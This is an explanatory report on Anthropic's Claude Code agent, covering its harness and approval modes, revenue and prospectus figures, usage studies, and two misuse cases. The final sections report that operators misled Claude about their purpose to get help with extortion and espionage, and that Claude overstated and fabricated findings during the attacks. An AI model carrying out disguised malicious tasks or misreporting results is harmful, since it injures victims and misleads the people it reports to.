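# Claude Code and Anthropic's agentic coding business, 2025 to 2026

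## How Claude Code works and how its revenue grew

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude language models. A coding agent is a language model that takes an instruction in ordinary language, chooses an action, such as editing a project file or running a test, reads the result and chooses the next action, continuing until it judges the job done. Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and opened it to the general public that May. By February 2026 it brought in close to a fifth of the company's revenue.

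Claude Code's revenue is one kind of evidence about how much of the work of making software a machine can take over. It shows that customers pay for the agent's work and how quickly their spending has grown, but it can't show whether the agent replaced programmers' hours or did work that nobody would otherwise have done.

### One failing test

Claude Code has two parts, a Claude model and a program around it called a harness. By itself, the model can only produce text. The harness supplies tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. It carries out whichever action the model picks and passes the result back as text.

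Suppose an online shop's software has an automatic test that checks that a 10% discount on a $50 order gives $45. The test fails because the program returns $49.90. The programmer types "fix the failing test". The model runs the tests, reads the error, searches the project for the discount function and opens the file. The function subtracts ten cents instead of 10% of the price. The model rewrites the line and runs the tests again. The discount test now passes, but a gift-card test that used to pass fails, with a total of minus $200. The model opens the gift-card file and finds code that worked around the old fault by passing 500 to the discount function to take $5 off. It changes that code to subtract the $5 directly and reruns the tests. They all pass, and the model reports what it changed.

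The shop is invented, but the order of steps follows Anthropic's product documentation, *How Claude Code works*. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. That judgement depends on the quality of the checks behind it. If the shop's programmers had never written a gift-card test, the agent could have stopped after the first edit and left customers with negative bills.

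A setting determines how often the programmer must approve a step. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and every command, so the shop example would pause five times, for three test runs and two edits. A mode that accepts edits automatically would cut that to three pauses, or to none if the programmer had also put the test command on a list of trusted commands. In plan mode, the model reads and proposes changes but edits nothing. In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier sorts actions by risk, reviewing most of them in the background and blocking the dangerous ones without asking the user. Recent versions start in auto mode, so users who keep this default supervise by interrupting rather than approving each step. Claude Code also copies each file before changing it so the user can undo edits, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems,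 such as a live database.

Older tools left most of these steps to the programmer. Autocomplete proposes the next few lines at the cursor, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. A chat assistant can write a whole function, but the programmer has to paste it into the file, run the tests and copy any error message back into the chat. In the shop example, the chat user would also have had to work out that a second file mattered. The agent's advantage is partly that it writes better code and partly that it edits the files, runs the tests and reads the errors itself.

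A model can take in only so much text at once, and the conversation, files and test output all count toward that limit. When they reach it, the harness condenses the conversation into a summary, which can omit instructions from early in the session. Users therefore keep standing rules in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

### From side project to teams of agents

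Boris Cherny, who joined Anthropic at the end of 2024, wrote the first version of Claude Code as a side project in an experimental division. Engineers across the company adopted it so quickly that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing them to use it, Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Anthropic released a research preview on 24 February 2025 with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made the tool generally available in May with the Claude 4 models. OpenAI released its own command-line agent, Codex CLI, in April 2025 and a cloud version in May, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies.

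Many users say coding agents crossed a threshold with the models released from November 2025, starting at Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.5. Before then, users typically corrected the agent's work as it went along, but afterwards some stopped writing code by hand. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a March 2026 talk in which Cherny said he had not written a line of code since November. He runs the product, so his habits are weak evidence about other people's. Adoption at Microsoft is stronger evidence because the company sells a rival, GitHub Copilot. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that engineering teams across Microsoft had widely adopted Claude Code. People with no programming background were also using it, to file taxes and book theatre tickets. Anthropic responded that month with Cowork, a version for office work, which Cherny's team built in about a week and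 a half, largely with Claude Code.

By late 2026 users could start Claude Code from a terminal, a code editor, a browser, the messaging service Slack or the automatic pipelines that companies use to test and release software. The main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which usually starts with its own empty memory and returns only a summary, so a long search does not fill the main agent's memory. Programmers can also run several sessions at once on separate copies of a project. Members of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison in July 2026 that Claude Tag, which takes requests in Slack, landed 65% of the team's product code changes (Willison 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Agents have worked in much larger groups outside programming. In September Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data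 over 21 hours.

### Testing the run-rate figures

Until October 2026, Anthropic published its run-rate revenue but no accounts. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, typically the latest month multiplied by twelve, while recognised revenue is what a company earned in a stated period. Outsiders could first compare the two on 26 October, when Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that US law requires before a share offering.

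| Date | Company run-rate | Claude Code run-rate | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | | over $0.5bn | company announcement |
| November 2025 | | about $1bn | company announcement |
| End of 2025 | $9bn | | Sacra |
| February 2026 | $14bn | over $2.5bn | company announcement |
| April 2026 | $30bn | | company announcement |
| May 2026 | $47bn | about $8bn | company announcement; outside estimate for Claude Code |
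| July 2026 | $65bn | | Sacra |
| October 2026 | $80bn | | Sacra |

The least well-supported figure is the $8 billion for Claude Code in May 2026. It circulates as a Sacra estimate, but Sacra's November 2026 profile gives no separate figure for the product.

Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, about half its year-end run-rate of $9 billion, because revenue grew quickly during the year. A $9 billion run-rate means $750 million in the latest month. Sacra, citing the S-1, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the last quarter. Monthly revenue of $610 million, $680 million and $750 million would add up to that amount. The first half of the year contributed only about $1.2 billion.

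The later figures are also consistent. Quarterly revenue multiplied by four is $18.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, $46.2 billion for the second and $67.8 billion for the third. The first is between the February and April run-rates, the second is just below May's $47 billion, and the third is slightly above July's $65 billion.

Sceptics had reasonably asked for this check. In June 2026 the investment blogger Cordle objected in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that investors were valuing Anthropic at 20.5 times an unaudited revenue figure, without information on its margins or largest customers. Morningstar's analysts asked in *How Anthropic makes money* how much usage customers had committed to by contract. The S-1 largely removes the suspicion that Anthropic inflated its run-rates. At the end of September, however, Anthropic held contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less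 than it had earned in the previous three months. The run-rate correctly measured the current pace of revenue, but most of it came from customers who could cut their usage at any time.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion for the company and $2.5 billion for Claude Code, which was about 18% of the total. If the outside estimate for May is right, Claude Code's share was about 17% then, so the product would have grown roughly in step with the company. Anthropic also said in February that Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the start of the year and that its weekly users had doubled, so most of that growth came from more users rather than higher spending per user. Businesses accounted for over half of Claude Code's revenue.

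Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue was probably well above 18%, because that figure leaves out revenue from other companies' programming tools. Those companies build Claude into their tools and pay through the API, the interface through which their software calls the model. When a programmer uses Claude inside Cursor, a popular AI code editor, the payment that reaches Anthropic counts as API revenue. Some Claude Code revenue comes from people using it for things other than coding, which slightly reduces the difference.

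### The prospectus and the share offering

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's (2026) report on the company's filing, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million.

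Sacra's account of the filing gives no separate revenue figure for Claude Code. It reports that in the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and 21% from subscriptions, but Claude Code earns money in both ways. The closest thing to a comparison of coders with other users is an average reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. People who use Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for work other than coding spend under $75 a month each. This modest average is consistent with the view that programmers and automated systems account for the heavy spending, but it does not measure what programmers spend.

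Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they provided 74% of revenue. A year earlier there were 950 such customers, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Anthropic also depends on the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI products. These marketplaces handled 48% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Lorica (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO*.

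A week after the first filing, Anthropic added its third-quarter results. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, mainly because Anthropic had to rent computing capacity at short notice and at high prices. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the slower sales growth on a weak period for Anthropic's models. He argued that users had disliked several Opus releases while OpenAI's new model impressed them, and he expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter. Sacra's October estimate of $80 billion a year is consistent with a recovery, since it equals about $6.7 billion a month, compared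 with an average of $5.7 billion in the third quarter.

Despite the slowdown, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. This was the largest sum on record, exceeding the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, up 17% from the offering price even as worries about AI pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Buyers now had the accounts that sceptics had asked for in June, including those for the slow quarter. The price they paid still reflects hopes for future revenue more than what the agent has done so far.

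### Rising bills and a customer that became a rival

Agents cost far more to run than chat assistants because at each step of the loop the model rereads the conversation so far, including the accumulated files and test results. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Suppose a task needs 30 steps, and at each the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 500. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the reading costs $6.00 and the writing $0.30. A chat question with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out costs under two cents. Discounts for text the model has already read reduce the reading cost, often by a lot, but the agent's task still costs far more than the chat question.

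A company's cost per developer can therefore rise while its number of developers stays the same. The smallest enterprise plan costs $20 per person per month plus usage at API rates, so four tasks like the one above would cost more than the monthly fee. By June 2026 customers were complaining, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said business revenue could be a critical weakness for Anthropic if companies rebelled against the expense. The article also cited data from the payments firm Ramp in which Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time that April.

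Anthropic's accounts to the end of September show no sign that customers were generally cutting their spending. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 companies were paying at least $100,000 a year, and that this averaged less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. The cost may be much more significant for an engineering department with its own budget than that average suggests.

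Anthropic has nonetheless faced price pressure. Negotiated discounts and the price cuts that came with new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company also told investors that Opus 5.5 had lowered customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. At that rate, a customer must run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. Usage has so far grown more than enough to make up the difference, but Anthropic needs it to keep growing because the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing.

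Cursor is the clearest case of a large coding customer reducing its reliance on Anthropic. Its editor brought Claude to many programmers before Claude Code existed, and Anthropic earned money from their use. Once Claude Code began competing for the same users, Cursor had a reason to stop relying on Anthropic's models. Its Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download and adapt. This lets Cursor keep its subscribers while paying Anthropic a smaller share of what they spend. Sacra reports that the contract-review company Spellbook similarly moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Losing any one customer would do limited damage, since none supplied more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A wider move by coding companies to cheap open models would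 be harder to absorb.

Lorica worries instead about reading too much into programmers' enthusiasm. Software developers take up AI tools unusually readily, and when software becomes cheaper to make, companies may simply order more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims. On this view, much of Claude Code's revenue could come from additional software, while programmers keep most of their existing work. Sales figures alone can't show whether this is happening.

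## What usage records show about who does the coding work

Anthropic's session records show in more detail than its revenue how programmers and Claude Code divide the work. A session is one continuous exchange between a user and Claude Code, and its transcript contains the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any test results. Anthropic has used these transcripts to estimate how often people hand over whole tasks, which decisions they keep for themselves and how often the work succeeds.

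### Transcripts that only a model reads

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's researchers do not read the transcripts. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of work a session involved, and a Claude model answers it for every transcript in the sample. The analysis tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), groups the answers and shows the researcher only the categories and the share of conversations in each.

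This lets a small team study hundreds of thousands of sessions, but mistakes are hard to find. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can open the conversations to check, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic's teams reword their questions many times over several weeks. Outside researchers who tried the tool in spring 2026 tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the model's answers with the text. Some questions that worked on WildChat still gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

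### Whole tasks and feedback loops

Since February 2025, Anthropic has used this kind of analysis for its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. The Index divides use into automation, where the model performs the task, and augmentation, where it helps a person perform it. The first report classified 43% of use as automation and 57% as augmentation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

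Automation and augmentation each have subtypes, which the online shop's failing discount test illustrates. In directive use, a programmer types "fix the failing test" and accepts the result, giving Claude the whole task with little further input. In a feedback loop, the programmer runs the tests by hand and pastes the gift-card error back to Claude. Anthropic counts both as automation. Augmentation covers task iteration, in which the programmer and Claude refine the fix together; learning, in which the programmer asks how the discount function works; and validation, in which Claude checks a fix that the programmer wrote.

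Anthropic (2025) applied these categories to 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025 on Claude Code and Claude.ai, its chat assistant.

| Type of use | Claude Code | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| Feedback loop | 35.8% | 21.3% |
| All automation | 79% | 49% |
| All augmentation | 21% | 51% |

The 79% automation figure includes feedback loops, in which a person stays involved, if only to paste in error messages. Only about 44% of Claude Code conversations were directive, meaning the person delegated the task with little input. If only directive conversations are counted, the gap between Claude Code and the chat assistant shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16. Both kinds of automation were more common on Claude Code, and directive use made up slightly over half of automation on both products.

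Part of the remaining gap comes from the harness. Claude Code runs the tests and reads the errors itself, so a job that would count as a feedback loop in a chat window can count as directive use, even if the programmer gives up no real decisions. Anthropic conceded in the study that agents blur the boundary between automation and augmentation. The subtypes can also be hard to tell apart. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. It called this a feedback loop, which counts as automation, but it could as easily be task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

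The April sample also came from unusual users. Claude Code had been out for about six weeks, and the study left out the Team and Enterprise plans that many companies buy. Anthropic estimated that start-up work accounted for 32.9% of Claude Code conversations. Its estimate for large enterprises is 23.8% in the body of the study but 13% in the summary. The 13% may be a mistake, because it is also roughly the start-up share on Claude.ai, which the study puts nearly 20 points below 32.9%. Anthropic used the model to infer the type of project from limited context, and called these results preliminary.

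### The automation share after April 2025

Later Index reports measured automation on Claude.ai and the API. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of API use as automation, compared with about half of Claude.ai use. In November 2025, the month sampled for the next report (Anthropic, 2026), the shares were 75% and slightly under half. These API figures aren't directly comparable with the 79% for Claude Code because they include services such as automated customer support, where a program sends the requests and there may be no person to collaborate with.

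For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a week in February 2026 and found slightly more augmentation on Claude.ai and a sharp fall in automation on the API. Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the API sample, and its harness splits each job into many small calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. Because a fragment of a session may look quite different from the whole, these changes do not show that people had taken work back from the model.

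The most recent Index report, from June 2026, gives more weight to another measure, a Claude model's 1-to-5 rating of how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. The average was 0.37 points higher on Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when they wanted the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, although people who choose an agent may also be more willing to delegate.

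### Planning and execution decisions

A session can count as automation even if the user made every important choice in it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures the division of labour more directly by counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

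In the shop example, the programmer made the planning decision to get the discount test to pass. Claude made all the execution decisions, such as which file to open and which line to rewrite. It also made a planning decision when it repaired the gift-card code instead of stopping to report the new failure. A choice like that can matter more than a dozen choices about which file to open, but a percentage of decisions doesn't reflect the difference.

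The typical session had about four turns, each a prompt from the user followed by work from Claude. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. The average was about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

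The kind of work changed over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, including deployment and monitoring, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data together grew from about 10% to 20%. Better models may have left fewer faults to fix, but newcomers with different jobs, who arrived as the user base doubled in early 2026, could account for some of the shift. Scientists, for example, use the agent largely for work other than building software. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 48.1% of those on Claude Code.

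The tasks also appear to have grown larger. Anthropic used real job postings to estimate what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. Estimates rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a change in the mix of work can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic advises against taking the dollar amounts literally because sessions match job postings only loosely. A freelancer's price also reflects how much work a job takes, which may have little to do with what the result was worth to the user.

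### Expertise without a job title

Users who understood their task got better results, whether or not they were programmers. In the June study, expertise means knowledge of the task. A Claude model rated it on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a Python script must apply to the accounts and notice when it gets a case wrong.

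Anthropic's strictest measure of a good result is verified success. A session counts if a Claude model judges that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, code committed to the project's history or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
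| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

"Trouble" means evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. The low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed, because someone who wanted an explanation of old code may get a good one and leave without running a test or thanking Claude.

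Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. Experts might do better simply because they choose easier or better-defined jobs. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, and the differences in the table remained. Similar adjustments greatly reduced another difference in the study. Claude wrote about 3,200 words per prompt for experts and 600 for novices, a fivefold difference. After adjustment for the task, the model and the user's occupation, each step up the scale added only 13%, or about 63% over the four steps from novice to expert.

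Comparing similar sessions doesn't correct for the fact that a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. Suppose two programmers get identical code from Claude, but only one asks it to run the tests. That request raises the programmer's expertise rating, and the passing tests then count as the hard evidence needed for verified success. A session that goes badly could also lower the expertise rating, because it gives Claude more occasions to correct the user. Rating expertise from only the first prompt, before anything had succeeded or failed, would be a cleaner test.

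A measure of experience that doesn't depend on the transcript offers some support. In the March Index report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded more often than newer users, by about five percentage points. The difference was about three points within the same narrow task, and four after further adjustment for the model, country and type of use. Claude still judged whether they succeeded, and people who got poor results may have quit before reaching six months. Time since signing up also measures practice with Claude rather than knowledge of accounting or law.

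Occupation affected success less than expertise did. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For at least partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. A Claude model inferred users' occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which it could do in about 70% of sessions. It was instructed not to treat coding itself as a sign that the user was a programmer. Managers did slightly better than software workers, but Anthropic notes that this may just be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as hard evidence of success.

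These figures show that people outside software can often get a working program for a job they understand, but not that they could replace software engineers. The rates by occupation compare different kinds of work, because each group chose its own tasks. A lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts as one session, and so does an engineer's change to a payment system.

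### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users also decide how closely to supervise the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

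These findings are compatible because approval and interruption are two ways to stop a mistake. In manual mode, the shop's programmer can refuse a bad edit without interrupting anything, but a programmer who has approved everything in advance can only step in while Claude is working. Similarly, people who had been using Claude.ai for at least six months were more likely than newer users to refine work with Claude over several rounds, and much less likely to hand over a whole task.

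Anthropic's interpretation of the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring is plausible but incomplete. In a classification by a Claude model, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more intervention. The study followed accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Recent versions start in auto mode, so a high rate of automatic approval would now be weaker evidence of trust.

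Most turns left little time to interrupt, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Supervising agents by interrupting them works only if someone is watching, and watching gets harder as people run more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

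### Work outside the sample

The June study covers only sessions in which a person converses with Claude Code. It leaves out automated pipelines, single commands that run without a conversation, and use through other companies' code editors. Anthropic says such non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer decisions there, because often nobody is present after the job starts. The 70% and 20% figures therefore describe supervised work and probably overstate the human role across all Claude Code use.

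The classifiers may also overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked some of its February results by hand, the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement in an action, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. That check covered API traffic, and it isn't clear whether the model that attributed decisions in June made the same error. For the June study, Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatic logs, which showed changed lines in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions. The logs are the better check because two language models can make the same mistake, but the logs don't show who made a decision or how much a user knew.

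Anthropic also cannot see what happened to the code afterwards. A commit shows that someone saved the work, but the team may have rewritten it the next day or never released it. The April 2025 study had the same limitation, and Anthropic acknowledged it both times.

Anthropic is also studying its own product. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic benefits from presenting its technology as revolutionary. Anthropic may benefit just as much from the finding that skilled people remain essential, since those people are its customers. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, though they saw only aggregated results. Anthropic could review their work for user privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy, but it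 could not block findings it disliked.

Early results broadly support the view that people direct the work and Claude carries it out. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, though it counted conversations rather than decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested a different judgement and found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with developers' known completion times. But both groups relied on Claude to read the transcripts, and METR had not finished its write-up when Anthropic described the trial in August 2026.

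## The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates the few accounts it suspects of serious abuse, described an espionage campaign in which it estimated that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Claude Code's loop can search for weaknesses in someone else's network as readily as for bugs in a company's own software. Nearly all the public evidence about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool and holds the records.

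### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, and copied and sorted files. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

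The operator put the criminal aim, the preferred methods and the rules for ranking targets in the file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Anthropic called this file only a guide, because the agent also made strategic decisions, such as which data to take. But Anthropic also said that Claude Code gave real-time help during break-ins, which suggests that a person was directing at least part of the work as it happened.

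Anthropic has described that person's role in two ways. In August, its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, when Anthropic presented its new case as an escalation, it wrote that humans in the earlier one had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true if Claude took part in every stage while a person directed it, but then "end-to-end" reveals little about how much the person did.

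### Operators and agent in GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, but published no evidence for the attribution.

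The operators misrepresented their purpose to get Claude to cooperate. They had built a framework that ran several copies of Claude Code at once and tracked their results.

| Phase | Operators | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Selected the organisations | Almost nothing |
| Surveying | Set the agent going | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel |
| Finding weaknesses | Read the findings and approved the attack | Found and tested weaknesses, wrote attack code |
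| Moving through the network | Approved the use of stolen logins and access to the most sensitive systems | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened |
| Taking data | Approved what to take | Searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Apparently passed access to other teams | Documented the operation so that work could resume later |

According to Anthropic's summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, a data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

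As in ordinary Claude Code sessions, people did most of the planning and Claude did most of the execution, but the spies seem to have delegated more than a typical programmer does.

### What the 80–90% estimate counts

The full report applies the 80–90% figure to "tactical" work, such as surveying systems, testing logins and sorting stolen files. The summary applies it to the whole campaign, which is a larger claim. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not say what unit it counted. The unit can't simply be hours, because Anthropic put the human share of total effort at 10–20%, while people contributed about 3–5% of the working time in the two timed examples, if the short times are paired with each other and the long times with each other.

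The estimate may also leave out human work done outside Claude, which Anthropic acknowledges it cannot see. If an operator spent a day checking stolen passwords by hand or discussing targets with superiors, Claude's records would not include it. The human share could therefore be larger than 10–20%, by an amount nobody outside the group can calculate.

Anthropic's summary first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person to approve each one, which supports Anthropic's view that the agent was working without step-by-step supervision. The rate is little evidence of how good the agent's decisions were, since much simpler programs also send several requests a second.

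Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. According to Anthropic, the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, which remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Careful validation is hard to fit into the two to ten minutes of human work in the break-in example, unless the framework did most of the checking or that break-in went smoothly.

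Unreliable work is also less of a problem for an attacker than for a software team. An attacker who tries thirty organisations and gets into a handful may consider the operation a success, but a company needs nearly every change to its payment system to work. So even if the 80–90% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that Claude Code could have done the same share of a programmer's job in 2025.

### Objections to the report

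Many security specialists doubted the account, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Without them or the names of any victims, outsiders could not confirm the intrusions or check whether the same group had attacked them too. China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved.

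Other critics questioned whether the campaign was new. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, standard tools for testing network security, which defenders already knew how to detect. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report, but concluded that a group no longer needs original tools if an agent can operate ordinary ones at scale.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Claude's false findings and the low number of successful intrusions partly answer his objection, because they indicate that the attackers had trouble with the models too.

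Others accepted the report, including MITRE, an American non-profit organisation whose public catalogue of attack campaigns, ATT&CK, helps security teams plan their defences. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, closely matches Anthropic's description but attributes the attack more cautiously, to an actor with a "likely China nexus". Almost every line cites Anthropic's report, so the entry shows that MITRE's editors found the account credible enough to record but adds no independent evidence that the events took place.

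### Anthropic's case for continued release

Anthropic argued in its report that it should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse on this scale because the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. It said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this case.

There is good evidence that AI helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI with speeding up both finding and fixing flaws.

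Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from AI. The NCSC argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a defender's agent works on systems its employer depends on, so a mistake could make a hospital's records unavailable, for example. An attacker loses little by breaking someone else's server. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

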